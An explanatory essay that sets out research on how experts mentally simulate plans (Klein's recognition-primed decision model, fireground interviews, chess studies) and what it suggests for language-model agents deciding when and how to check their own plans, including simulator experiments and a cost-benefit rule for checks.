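# How experts mentally simulate their actions, and what language-model agents can take from it when checking their own plans

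## How experts decide, and what it means for an agent to check its plan

Naturalistic decision-making is the study of how experienced people decide in real settings, under time pressure, uncertainty and high stakes. Its researchers interview and observe experts such as firefighters, pilots, nurses and military officers. One of their best-known findings is that an expert facing a problem often thinks of a single course of action, imagines carrying it out, and then acts on it, repairs it or drops it. Imagining a sequence of events step by step to see where it leads is called mental simulation. It also interests people who build AI systems, because programs called language-model agents now carry out long tasks on their own, and an agent that noticed a flaw in its plan before acting could avoid some serious mistakes.

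The field grew out of dissatisfaction with standard laboratory experiments on decision-making, which gave inexperienced volunteers a fixed set of options and measured how far their choices fell short of a mathematical ideal. Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, complained that such experiments recorded what people fail to do but not what they do instead. In the mid-1980s, the US Army Research Institute began paying several people to find out, including Gary Klein, a psychologist who ran a small research company in Ohio. In September 1989 the institute brought more than thirty of these researchers together in Dayton. The book that followed, *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), includes a chapter in which Raanan Lipshitz compares nine models of real-world decisions. All nine give understanding the situation at least as much weight as judging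 possible actions.

### The fireground study

One of the best known of the nine came from interviews with fire officers in 1985. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) asked how the person in command at a fire decides what to do with only seconds to choose. They guessed that officers would have no time to consider many options and would compare only two. They thought this hypothesis was radical, but it did not go far enough, because most of the time the officers denied comparing any options.

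Seven of the ten fire departments the team approached took part. The 26 officers they interviewed (sixteen chiefs, four captains and six lieutenants) averaged 23 years of experience, and none had fewer than twelve. Each described at least one incident that had tested them as a commander. The 32 incidents were 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. Each interview took about two hours. The officer first told the whole story without interruption. Then the interviewer went back through it along a timeline, asking at each point what the officer had seen and known, what they were trying to achieve, and what else they could have done.

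In this study, a "decision point" is a moment when the officer could have taken a different course. The researchers found 156 of them, about five per incident. The officers estimated that 78% of the decisions took less than a minute. The researchers judged that at 61% of the points, the officer was about to lose control of the fire or someone's life was in danger.

They then sorted the points by how the officer had arrived at the action:

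- At 127 points (81%) the officer matched the situation to a familiar type. Someone who has attended hundreds of house fires sees another one as a house fire of a certain kind, and the usual response comes with the recognition. At three of these points the officer recalled one particular earlier event. One saw a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered another that had fallen, and had the crowd moved back.
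- At 18 points the officer deliberated, consciously setting two or more options side by side. Even then one consideration usually settled it. An officer who needed to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned chose a hand ladder over the charred supports because the ladder was safer.
- At 11 points the officer had no ready-made response and had to construct one.

Twelve of the 29 decisions in the last two groups came from one fire, which burned for a week at an oil pumping station. None of the people who first fought it had experience with a fire like it.

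### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein and his co-workers built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. In the model, an expert recognises a situation as typical, thinks of one action, and simulates that action if in doubt. Having recognised the situation, the expert knows which goals are realistic, which cues deserve attention, what to do, and what to expect. An expectation here is a prediction, stated or felt, of what one should observe next if one has read the situation correctly.

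The model has three forms of increasing difficulty, and Klein and colleagues describe a fire that illustrates two of them. An officer arrived at a four-storey apartment building and saw no smoke from the front. In the basement he found the laundry chute in flames. He recognised a fire climbing a vertical shaft, and because the standard response is to get above it with water, he sent a hose upstairs. Acting on recognition in this way is the simplest form. He did not weigh evacuating the building against fighting the fire, because he had no reason to evacuate while he could still contain it.

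But the fire had already passed the floors his crew could reach in time. Walking back to the front, the officer saw smoke coming from under the eaves. This didn't fit his first reading of the fire, so he had to work out what was happening, which is the model's second form. He pictured the fire running up the chute to the fourth floor, hitting the ceiling and spreading along the corridor towards the street. That explanation changed his goal from putting the fire out to finding the people inside, and he called for more crews. The building burned out, but everyone escaped. Sometimes an officer acts before he has an explanation, as when one ordered his crew out of a house that had grown strangely hot and quiet.

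Klein found that people in this position tend to build a story that accounts for the evidence. If two readings compete, they may build a story for each and judge which is more coherent. This method can go badly wrong. The 1993 volume by Klein and colleagues gives the example of an Israeli general deciding what to do about a Libyan airliner that had strayed off course, seemed to prepare to land, and then fled westward. The general tried to imagine why an honest pilot would behave like that, could not, and took his failure as evidence that the flight was not legitimate. It was an ordinary passenger flight, and most of the people on board died when Israeli fighters brought it down.

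The third form bears most directly on checking a plan. The expert understands the situation and has an action in mind, but something about it raises a doubt, so the expert imagines carrying it out before giving the order. Officers in the fireground study did this before pulling a driver from a crashed car and before securing a woman who hung from a highway overpass. In a smaller example, a command team at a forest fire planned to move its crews along a particular road. One member pointed out that a slight shift in the wind would bring the fire across it. The others could imagine this, so they closed the road and used a less convenient one. The team imagined using the road it preferred, saw how that could fail, and went to the next without listing the merits of the two.

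Judging options one at a time differs from the textbook method in structure as well as speed. In the textbook method, the decision-maker scores every option on every criterion (cost, safety, time), adds up each option's scores and picks the highest total, so there is no answer until all the scoring is done. An expert who judges options one at a time asks whether the first will work here and moves to the next only if it won't. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, which means settling for a solution that is good enough. Simon had not explained how people could count on finding a workable option without generating a long list first. In the recognition-primed model, they can because experience brings a workable option to mind first.

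The effort saved depends heavily on the claim that an expert's first ideas are usually good. If each idea has an even chance of working, a person who considers them one at a time will examine two on average to find a good one. If nine ideas in ten work, the average is about 1.1. Klein and others later tested the claim on chess players and found that the first moves they thought of were much better than chance. Judging options one at a time also means the expert always has some action ready if time runs out, which matters when a fire is growing exponentially. Simulation also shows where an option fails, so the expert can fix it, whereas a score in a grid only ranks the option as it stands.

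Deciding by recognition finds the best option only by luck, as Klein accepted in his chapter of the 1993 volume. He also warned that recognition can produce tunnel vision and self-deception in some tasks, such as working out the worst thing an enemy might do, where one should not settle for the first plausible answer. Later researchers tried to guard against this. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), a review, describes an extension of the model by Marvin Cohen and others in which the decision-maker also monitors their first interpretation, and questions and checks it when the situation looks unusual.

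### How far the evidence goes

The fireground study relies on officers' memories of their own thinking. About a third of the incidents were less than three months old at the interview, but four were more than five years old. Psychologists had already shown in experiments that people can be wrong about why they did something. Klein and colleagues knew this and tried to limit the problem. They asked officers to recreate what they had been seeing and thinking at a given moment, rather than simply asking why they acted. They also looked first for evidence that officers had deliberately compared options, and considered other explanations only when they found none. Officers could easily have agreed that they had weighed alternatives, but they insisted that they had not.

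The coding is a bigger worry because officers seldom saw themselves as choosing, so the researchers often had to infer where the decision points lay. If an officer couldn't name an alternative, the interviewer asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes suggested an option outright. The officer had compared nothing at the points added this way, so the procedure raises the share of decisions counted as recognition. The researchers also asked for difficult incidents, in which people should deliberate more, and this lowers the share. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

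The team also did not measure whether two coders working separately would have sorted the same decisions into the same groups. Coding one incident took between three and seven hours, so they judged a formal test impractical and had colleagues read and criticise each account instead. The report's tables list 18 deliberated decisions, while its discussion gives 16 in which an officer weighed one option against another. The discrepancy changes nothing important, but it is consistent with the team having needed several attempts to settle its categories.

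The researchers also did not score whether the decisions were right. They wanted to describe how experienced officers decide, and they mention in passing that some of the decisions were errors. The 81% therefore measures how often officers went by recognition, not how often it served them well. The study also has no count of how often officers simulated an action before ordering it. The evidence for that step consists of individual cases, some very detailed. Klein and his co-authors wrote that they did not offer their data as firm evidence for the model, and they presented the interviews as a source of hypotheses.

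One objection to the central finding is that officers might compare options without being aware of it, so interviews would not reveal the comparison. In the 1993 volume, Klein replied that nobody can prove that something is not happening, and that the burden of proof lies with those who believe in the hidden comparison. He added that people seem unable to carry out an analytical comparison in under a minute. Klein's placement of the burden is reasonable, but the finding still covers only conscious thought.

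Several later studies counted decisions in a similar way, and the same volume collects the results of five, including the first.

| Who was deciding | Decision points | Share by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Urban fire officers (the 1985 study) | 156 | 80% |
| Expert fire officers, second study | 48 | 58% |
| Novice fire officers, second study | 33 | 46% |
| Commanders at forest fires | 110 | 51% |
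| Trainee tank platoon leaders | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

The figure for experienced fire officers probably dropped from 80% to 58% because the 1985 study counted every decision point, including trivial ones, while the second study counted only non-routine ones. So 80% is a fair summary of all the decisions a commander makes at a difficult fire, and 58% is fairer for the hard ones. Both figures may be too low, because the coders treated any sign that a person had contrasted two options as analysis, even if the person gave up partway. The coding had improved by then, and one later check found that coders agreed on 87% to 94% of their judgements.

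The design engineers had plenty of time but still went by recognition in 60% of difficult cases, so haste cannot be the only reason that experts skip comparing options. The kind of problem also matters. The forest-fire commanders, who averaged 24 years of experience, relied on recognition for 56% of their decisions about the fire but only 39% of their decisions about the organisation, such as whether to relieve someone of command.

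Other groups have reported higher figures. Klein, summing up the work to 1997, put the range for experienced personnel at 50% to 95%, and cited a study of real air-defence incidents on US Navy cruisers in which officers compared options less than 5% of the time. The interview study *Understanding pre-hospital blood transfusion decision-making for injured patients* cites research in which 91% of decisions by anaesthetists who had trouble securing a patient's airway were recognition-primed. These percentages depend on how the researchers chose and defined the decisions they studied, so the spread is weak evidence of a real difference between professions.

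Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) gathered evidence that depends less on memory. They recorded first-person video at incidents attended by the UK fire service, had the footage coded independently, and then used it to prompt the commanders' recollections. The commanders departed markedly from the orderly decision process that official guidance assumed. This is good support for Klein's claim that experts in the field do not follow the textbook. His account of what goes on in their heads instead still relies heavily on what they report.

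### Agents, plans and self-checks

The recognition-primed model also covers what happens after the expert acts. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025), which draws on the model to study how programmers review each other's code, describes a loop in which the decision-maker tests an action first in imagination and then in practice, and reassesses the situation if the result differs from the prediction. Language-model agents also work in a loop, which is why people compare them to this model.

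A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to adapt what it does next. A language model by itself only produces text, so engineers build a language-model agent by wrapping the model in ordinary computer code called a harness. The harness sends the model a description of the task and of the tools it may use. The model writes some reasoning and names an action, such as running a command or searching the web. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

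Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent might write a plan, a sequence of actions it intends to take: create the new tables, copy the records, compare the totals, point the website at the new database, and delete the old one. A checker can examine this whole plan before the agent acts. Some agents name only the next command, so a checker can examine only that command in advance and has to infer any longer plan from what the agent does.

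A self-check is any step in which an agent examines its own plan or next action, before or while carrying it out. In the database example, the agent might reread the list before starting and notice that customers will keep placing orders during the copying, so the copy will lack the newest records. It might stop just before the deletion and check whether the totals matched. Or it might predict that the copy will produce 40,000 records, see 38,500, and find out why. A harness that blocks every deletion also protects the old database, but this is not a self-check, because the harness applies a fixed rule and the agent doesn't examine its plan or action.

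Most of these checks need some prediction of what an action will do. Researchers call whatever supplies that prediction a world model. It takes the current state of the environment and an action, and predicts the next state. Given "40,000 records in the old database, new tables empty" and the action "copy everything", a world model returns "40,000 records in both". It can be part of the agent, as when the harness prompts the language model to predict what the command will change, or a separate program built for the purpose. Trying the copy on a spare database is an experiment, not a use of a world model. It requires setting up the spare but gives a real result, while a world model gives a forecast that may be wrong.

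Like a fire officer who mentally simulates a plan, an agent that checks its own plan can go ahead with it, repair it or drop it. But the two processes are similar only in outline, and this similarity isn't evidence that the agent's check works, or that it works for the same reasons as the officer's.

### When a finding about people applies to an agent

To judge how useful a finding about human experts is for building an agent, it helps to ask whether the agent has the mechanism behind the finding and whether anyone has tested the finding in agents.

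The question about mechanism is useful only when asked about each part of the human finding separately. One part is the officers' habit of considering one option at a time, which makes sense for them partly because a fire grows while they think. An agent moving a database is rarely in that position, and its harness can call the language model ten times at once to get ten plans. When calls cost little and the task can wait, the fireground research gives no reason to stop at one plan. The habit also depends on the first idea being good, which in people comes from long experience with results they could see. A language model's first idea may be good too, because the model has learned from an enormous amount of text, including many accounts of things going right and wrong. But this has to be measured for each kind of task and can't be inferred from the officers' 23 years on the job.

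Simulation also consists of outward steps and the knowledge behind them. An officer who imagines lifting an injured driver out of a car draws on a feel for how bodies and bent metal behave. An agent draws on its world model, so the value of its simulation depends on how accurate that model is for the commands and websites the agent deals with. If the predictions are poor, the agent can go through every step and learn nothing, and it may even do worse by dropping a plan that would have worked.

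Sometimes engineers build the mechanism into an agent themselves. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) recommends using a model that psychologists have tested against human data as the pattern for how calls to the language model fit together. One of its examples is a conversation system that generates several possible remarks, uses separate calls to evaluate each in context, and then picks one. The paper describes this as an explicit form of mental simulation, but it differs from the fire officer's simulation on the very point that the human research was about, because the system considers several candidates and the officer considers one.

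Finding out whether a check helps an agent requires a test, because an argument about mechanism can't settle the question. An experimenter can give the same agent the same tasks with and without the check, then measure how many it completes, how much harm it does along the way and how much computation the check takes. Even if the agent clearly does better with the check, the cause may be uncertain, because the check makes the language model write more before it acts, and more writing can help whatever it is about. To show that imagining the outcome helped, the experimenter needs a third group of runs in which the agent writes just as much about its task without being asked to imagine anything. If those runs improve just as much, the check may still be worth using, but the improvement didn't come from imagining the outcome as the fire officers did.

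## Deciding whether a plan needs simulating

Simulating a plan takes time and sometimes leads a person or agent to drop a plan that would have worked, so it isn't worth doing before every action. In the recognition-primed model, the expert simulates only when in doubt, and Klein thought that acting without simulating was probably the most common case.

### Klein's conditions

Klein also suggested that people rely on recognition when they are experienced, have little time, and face changing circumstances and vague goals. He thought comparing options side by side suits novices, people with ample time, and anyone who must find the best option rather than a workable one, justify the choice to others, or settle a dispute between colleagues with different priorities. It also suits computationally complex problems, where so many quantities interact that someone has to calculate the answer. One of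 his examples of when to compare options is the Denver police department's choice of a bullet, which had to satisfy both officers and citizens. Nobody was in a hurry, expertise was low, and the problem stayed the same while people worked on it.

Klein was speculating about these conditions, and they don't directly settle whether to simulate. An officer with no time to compare three options may still have ten seconds to imagine carrying out one. Novices need to check their plans more than experts do, because their first idea is less likely to work, but they also have less of the knowledge that makes a simulation worth running.

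Two laboratory experiments in *When should I trust my gut?* (2012), one about basketball and the other about telling genuine designer handbags from fakes, support the condition about experience. In both, intuition did better relative to analysis among people who knew the subject well. But these were judgements that people can't easily break into parts, so the result may not extend to a plan with ten separate steps.

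### How good first ideas are

In the best-known test of an expert's first idea, *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (1995), Klein, Wolf and colleagues gave 16 skilled chess players four difficult positions each and asked them to think aloud while looking for a good move. They recorded the first move each player mentioned, whether or not the player chose it. Panels of grandmasters had already analysed the games the positions came from and awarded points to the moves they considered playable.

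The four positions had 124 legal moves in total, and the grandmasters had given points to 20 of them (16%). Of the 64 first moves, 41 (64%) had earned points. Players choosing legal moves at random would have picked about ten that earned points.

But chance is easy to beat, because most legal moves in chess are poor, and the players themselves rated them as poor. Of the 64 first moves, 23 earned nothing, so a player who always trusted the first idea would have gone wrong in more than a third of these positions. That is a good reason to look again when the position is hard.

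A better comparison, made by Moxley and colleagues in 2012, is between a player's first move and the move the same player chooses after thinking. Players had five minutes per position. According to *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023), the stronger players' first moves were already better than the weaker players', but in complex positions players at every level tended to improve on their first move by thinking longer. Chassy and colleagues add that players typically spend two or three minutes familiarising themselves with the position before proposing a move, so a "first move" in such an experiment, and perhaps in the 1995 study, may not be a snap judgement.

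Very strong chess players lose less by hurrying. Chassy and colleagues cite a 1988 experiment by Calderwood and others in which masters kept up the quality of their moves when they had about five seconds for each, instead of the usual two minutes or so. Class B players, who are well below master strength, played worse at the faster pace.

Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, looked for the skill level at which players can trust their first idea. They tested 92 players with an average rating just under the usual threshold for an expert. Each player had 15 seconds to pick a move, 45 seconds to list others, and four minutes to calculate and make a final choice. An earlier study that included grandmasters had used the same positions and found that the first move was the best and that quality fell with each further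 idea. The weaker players' first moves were not significantly better than their later ones, and they kept the first move as their final choice only 37% of the time.

Neuroscience News, however, reported a study of professional games in which faster moves tended to be better, even after the researchers allowed for the complexity of the position and for time pressure. Players think longest about positions they find hard, where they make worse moves anyway, so the finding doesn't show that thinking makes moves worse.

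### Commanders at real incidents

Cohen-Hatton and colleagues studied British fire commanders using helmet-camera footage from 33 incidents, ranging from minor ones to major road accidents. Coders labelled the commanders' activity as assessing the situation, forming a plan or carrying one out, and the researchers analysed which activity followed which. Official guidance puts planning between assessment and action, but in the footage assessment led straight to action significantly more often than to planning. This was true even at the start of an incident, when planning should be easiest to see.

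The commanders may have skipped planning because the situation brought the action to mind, as Klein's model suggests. Or they may have planned silently. A three-second simulation does not show on video unless the commander mentions it. The footage is therefore good evidence that commanders seldom plan aloud, but weak evidence about how often they simulate.

A second 2015 paper, Cohen-Hatton and Honey's *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue*, describes an attempt to change the habit. The researchers taught commanders to ask themselves three quick questions once they had an action in mind: why they were doing it, what they expected to happen, and whether the benefits were worth the risks. In the first experiment, 48 commanders from 11 fire services received about an hour of either this training or the standard kind, then took charge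 of three incidents in virtual reality. The second experiment staged the same incidents on a training ground, and the third used a real house fire lit for the experiment.

In all three experiments, commanders with standard training tended to go directly from assessing the incident to acting. Those who had learned the questions were more likely to form an explicit plan and to anticipate how the incident would develop. The experiments don't show whether the extra planning led to better decisions, because the researchers coded only how the commanders worked.

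Cohen-Hatton and Honey also give an example of a fast response going wrong. A commander hears that people are trapped in a building and sends a crew in at once. But if the smoke suggests an imminent backdraft (an explosion when air reaches an oxygen-starved fire), the commander may need to do something else first.

### Offering agents a perfect simulator

An agent that can simulate also has to decide when to do it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents make that decision. They used nine models that accept images as well as text, and gave them four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake on a grid without falling in, finding a location in a realistic 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes onto targets in the puzzle Sokoban.

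At each turn the agent could act for real or first try the action in a world model, which was an exact copy of the environment. The world model's predictions were therefore correct, so any trouble had to come from how the agent used them. The researchers tested each agent without the world model, with it as an option, and with an instruction to use it before every real action.

| Model | Attempts using the optional simulator | Success without simulator | Success, optional | Success, compulsory |
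|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

When models could choose to use the simulator, success fell for six, stayed level for one and rose slightly for two. Each model tried each task only once per condition, so a change of one or two points means little. Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator in nearly every attempt and had the largest drop, eight points.

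The researchers also gave the models four sets of questions about pictures, with a video generator as the world model. The two Llama models called the generator on just over a third of the questions. The others called it on fewer than 10%, and GPT-5 never did. Accuracy barely changed when the models had access to the generator.

To find out what went wrong, Qian and colleagues compared runs with and without the simulator. They read 60 cases, drew up categories, and had GPT-4o label the rest. Its main label matched theirs in 82% of those 60 cases. They estimated the rate of misuse at about 15%. In the four interactive tasks, the simulator hurt more often than it helped. Agents repeated the same actions, kept replanning without progress, misread what the simulator showed, or lost track of the goal. When the simulator helped, it mostly improved the plan or the agent's understanding of the current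 state.

On the picture questions, agents often wrote vague requests, got ambiguous videos and became more confused. They also tended to use the simulator to confirm an answer they had already reached, and a plausible video of a wrong answer could reinforce the mistake. Qian and colleagues recommend that an agent simulate several possible answers and keep the one whose predicted details best match what it observes.

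Attempts with more simulator calls succeeded less often. Qian and colleagues interpret repeated calls as a sign of unresolved confusion. If they are right, the calls may result from the agent's difficulties rather than cause them, much as a chess professional thinks longer because a position is hard.

The steep drop in success when simulation was compulsory is partly an effect of the experiment's design. An attempt could last at most 15 turns, and in Qian and colleagues' procedure a simulated action uses up a turn just as a real one does. GPT-4o-mini averaged about 12 simulator calls in attempts of about 14 turns, so it had almost no turns left for the task. GPT-5 averaged between four and five calls in about 11 turns, and its success fell much less. The result is a good reason not to check every step when steps are limited, but it is weak evidence on whether foresight made the individual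 decisions worse.

Qian and colleagues conclude that the agents' main weakness was in choosing what to simulate, interpreting the result and acting on it. They doubt that prompting alone can teach an agent when to simulate, and recommend training. The nine models they tested all date from 2024 or 2025 and include no Claude or Gemini models, so newer ones may do better.

### Training an agent to decide when to plan

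Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, trained agents to make this decision. At each turn their agent, SR²AM, decides whether to make a new plan, continue the current one or act without planning. If it plans, it writes down the current state, an action, the state it expects to follow, the next action, and so on for as many steps as it chooses. One language model does all of this, so it serves as its own world model.

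Deng and colleagues made their training examples from transcripts of DeepSeek-V3.2 working through problems. A second language model marked the steps that called for planning and wrote out the plan implied at each. Deng and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, on about 10,800 of these examples. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted problems and was rewarded mainly for correct answers.

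The finished SR²AM agent averaged 71.3% on eleven tests of mathematics, science, data tables and web research. DeepSeek-V3.2, more than twenty times larger, scored 73.2% with the same tools. MiroThinker, a competing agent about the same size as SR²AM, scored 74.2% but wrote about twice as much reasoning.

Reinforcement learning mostly made the agent look further ahead. Its average planning horizon (the number of steps in a plan) grew by 22.8%, while the share of turns on which it planned rose only from 84% to 86%. Most plans were still short. After training, the agent made plans of two or more steps on 15% of its turns, up from 5%.

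Before the reinforcement learning, Deng and colleagues also retrained the model with one part missing at a time. Without the option to skip planning, the model wrote 11% more reasoning and scored 65.2% instead of 66.6%. It also scored 65.2% when they replaced the chain of actions and predicted states with plans in ordinary prose. A model trained on DeepSeek's original reasoning, with no added plans, scored 65.3% and wrote 22% less. The test used 330 questions, each run three times, so these differences in score could be due to chance.

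A smaller version of the agent had a larger advantage. After equal amounts of reinforcement learning, it scored 56.2% and wrote a third less than the same base model reasoning freely, which scored 47.6%. However, the smaller SR²AM had also learned from examples made with a stronger model, o4-mini. When Deng and colleagues trained both kinds of agent on examples from o4-mini, the gap before any reinforcement learning was between 1.2 and 3.5 points.

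Deng and colleagues measured overall accuracy and cost, but left for later work whether the agent planned on the turns where planning was most useful. Their tasks also gave the agent no reason to learn extra care before an action that could do lasting damage, because a wrong answer carried the same penalty on every question and the agent only searched, read and calculated.

### When a check pays

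The stakes have to enter the decision along with the chance of a mistake. On average, a check is worth running when

p·r·L > c + (1 − p)·f·D

Here p is the chance that the plan is faulty, r is the share of faults the check catches, and L is the loss avoided by catching one. The left side is the average loss the check prevents. On the right, c is the loss from running the check, which the agent incurs every time. The other term is the average loss from false alarms, where 1 − p is the chance that the plan is sound, f is the rate at which the check wrongly objects to a sound plan, and D is the loss from each false alarm, such as time spent repairing something that wasn't broken.

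Suppose one plan in ten is faulty (p = 0.1) and the check catches half the faults (r = 0.5). Running the check uses 1 unit (c = 1). It also wrongly flags a fifth of sound plans (f = 0.2), and each false alarm wastes 5 units (D = 5). The right side is then 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 = 1.9. If catching a fault saves 100 units, the left side is 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5, so the agent should check. If it saves only 20, the left side is 1, so the agent should go ahead without checking. The two sides are equal when catching a fault saves 38 units.

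The benefit of thinking further ahead can be measured directly in chess. *Science of Chess*, an article on chess.com, describes a study in which researchers ran the chess program Stockfish twice on each position, once with a very shallow search and once with a much deeper one, then used the deeper search to score the move each had picked. The difference in score shows how much the deeper search improved the choice of move in that position, and it is zero if both searches pick the same move.

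The rule also helps explain the experts' habits. Experience lowers p and a growing fire raises c, so a veteran facing a familiar fire has good reason to act at once. A doubt means that p has gone up. In the experiment by Qian and colleagues, the simulator was perfect, but r was lower than it could have been because agents misread the results, and every simulation used up turns. For a new agent, these numbers have to be measured, because a wrong guess at r or f can easily reverse the answer.

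Irreversible actions matter because they can make L much larger. If an agent creates a database table with the wrong columns, it can delete the table and start again, so L is only the work of redoing it. If it deletes the only copy of the customer records, L is the value of the records. With the other numbers as before, even if the agent is nearly sure of its plan and p is only 0.02, the check is still worth doing if the loss exceeds 198 units. An agent that simulates only when in doubt would skip this check, so it should have a second trigger that depends on the action, however confident it is.

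GPT-5's results in the experiment by Qian and colleagues fit this idea. Its clearest gains from the optional simulator came on the frozen lake, where success rose from 77% to 89%, and in Sokoban, where it rose from 6% to 14%. In both games a single wrong move can ruin the attempt, because the player falls in or pushes a box into a corner and can't pull it out. But these results come from one model, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's success rate on the frozen lake fell by 16 points with the simulator.

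High stakes don't always favour a longer check. When people are trapped in a fire, waiting can be as irreversible as acting, and both c and D include the harm done by the delay. Repeating the same check may also help little. In the example, a plan that passes once still has a 6.5% chance of being faulty. A second check would be worth running if it caught half of the remaining faults, but an agent that repeats the same reasoning will probably miss what it missed before. Making the action reversible is often better. An agent that renames the old database and deletes it a month later greatly reduces L and no longer has to predict everything correctly.

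## How to simulate a plan step by step

Klein and Beth Crandall, a colleague at his research company, reviewed cases in which someone had imagined events unfolding, and used them to describe how people build mental simulations. Klein illustrates their account with a car rescue from the fireground study.

Klein and colleagues describe a rescue squad commander who reached a crashed car with an unconscious driver stuck inside. None of the doors worked. Firefighters were yelling for the "jaws of life", a hydraulic tool that pries metal apart, which was the standard procedure. The commander hesitated because he had noticed that the crash had severed the roof supports. He had once talked about lifting a victim out of a car, and here the crew could do that by pushing the roof off. For a few seconds he pictured how they would move the driver, at what angle, where a sled would support the back, and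 how they would make the turn. The rescue worked in his imagination. He went through it at least once more and it still worked, so he guided his crew through it and they got the driver out.

### Building the sequence

In Klein and Crandall's account, a person first decides where the simulation starts and ends. The car rescue simulation started with the driver stuck under a loose roof and ended with the driver safely outside. The person then chooses the causal factors, the few things that will determine how one state turns into the next. For the car, these might be the driver's weight, the width of the opening and the risk to the spine. Next, the person puts together a sequence of imagined states. Klein calls each change from one state to the next a transition.

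*Sources of Power* (1998), Klein's book about this research, lists three tests that people then apply to the sequence: whether it makes sense (coherence), whether it will get them what they need (applicability), and whether it includes too much or too little (completeness). If the sequence fails a test, they may change the ends or the factors, or reconsider what they wanted to find out, and then rebuild it.

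If the simulation passes, the person runs it. For a plan, this means going through every step looking for trouble, as the squad commander did, and judging the plan by how serious the trouble is. Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, gives the example of Iranian fighter jets circling a US Navy cruiser. An obvious defence was to fire chaff, which diverts incoming missiles. The officer in charge of electronic warfare imagined doing this and realised that his ship lay between the jets and the flagship it was protecting. A missile that missed the cruiser might fly on towards the flagship, so he rejected the idea.

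When people check a plan, they mostly simulate forwards. They can also simulate backwards, from what they see now to what must have caused it, which is how Klein and Crandall explain diagnosis. Klein points out that simulating one option thoroughly can take as much effort as comparing several, so an expert who considers only one is not necessarily being lazy.

### Three factors and six transitions

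Klein and Crandall noticed that the simulations in their cases were simple. Each seemed to depend on only a few factors, rarely more than three, and to run for about six transitions. Klein compares this to having to design a machine with only three moving parts. In *Sources of Power*, he attributes the limit to working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are thinking about.

Experts can work around the limits of mental simulation by treating several transitions as one unit. For example, a fire commander who has gotten a hose to the second floor hundreds of times might imagine it as a single step. Experts can also write the steps down or draw a diagram. Even so, Klein found that people have trouble when a problem has many parts that affect one another.

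The numbers three and six are rules of thumb that Klein and Crandall got from reading cases, not from an experiment. They depend on what people mentioned, and an expert may not mention a factor that seems too obvious. They also depend on how finely one divides the action, since lifting the driver out of the car could be one transition or five. The numbers are good evidence that the simulations people report are short, but six is not a precise limit for someone planning a job.

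Klein's most detailed example of a three-factor simulation is about Poland's move to a market economy. He asked Andrzej Bloch, an expert on the country, to imagine how the economy would do in each quarter of 1990. Bloch chose to track inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. He expected annual inflation to jump from 80% to about 1,000%, then fall after about three months because people could no longer afford to buy much. Unemployment would start to rise after six months as unproductive industries closed, perhaps to 10%, and the dollar would go from 700 zlotys to 1,400.

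When the two men reviewed the forecast a year later, Bloch had been right about inflation, which hit 1,000% in January and February and fell to 20–25% by April. But unemployment had risen more slowly than he expected, and the dollar had stopped at about 900 zlotys. Bloch thought both forecasts were wrong because the government had been less ruthless than it had promised. His simulation had largely assumed that the promised reform would happen. Klein concluded that it's difficult or impossible to build a useful simulation without enough knowledge of the subject, but Bloch had that knowledge and still got two of his three variables wrong.

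### The overpass rescue

A second rescue in the fireground report shows the same weakness over a much shorter time. A semi-conscious woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging from the metal supports of a sign. When the commander arrived, two of his crew had climbed out and were holding her arms and legs. He needed to secure her before she fell.

The usual equipment was a Kingsley harness, which snaps on from the front, but the woman was face down. The commander imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger both her and his crew. He judged that attaching the harness from behind would severely strain her back, and tests the next day confirmed this. He next thought of a Howd strap, a loop that can go round a victim in several ways, but it also attaches from the front. He tried to think of another way to use the strap but found nothing simple enough to talk his crew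 through.

His fourth idea was a ladder belt, which firefighters wear round the waist and clip to a ladder so they won't fall. It has one buckle and goes on easily from behind, and a rope could connect it to the crew above. He ordered it less than a minute after arriving.

The woman had the ladder belt on, and the crew were struggling to add a Howd strap when she began to roll off the support. A ladder crew had come up from the road below and said they were ready to catch her, so the commander had her guided down on the belt. But ladder belts are made to fit sturdy firefighters in thick coats, and she was slender and limp, so she slipped through it and fell into the arms of the crew below.

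The commander realised afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists and used it to hold her, or perhaps raise her. Firefighters no longer thought of rope as a main rescue tool, and the option didn't occur to him at the time, even though his plan already included a rope to connect the belt to the crew.

His simulations worked well for the factors he included. He correctly foresaw the strain on her back and rejected three poor options in under a minute. But he left out how loosely the belt would fit, so imagining the rescue again would probably have given the same answer. He also overlooked the rope, which was a missing option rather than a missing factor. Simulating the ladder belt more carefully might have shown that it would slip, but wouldn't by itself have given him the idea of tying her wrists.

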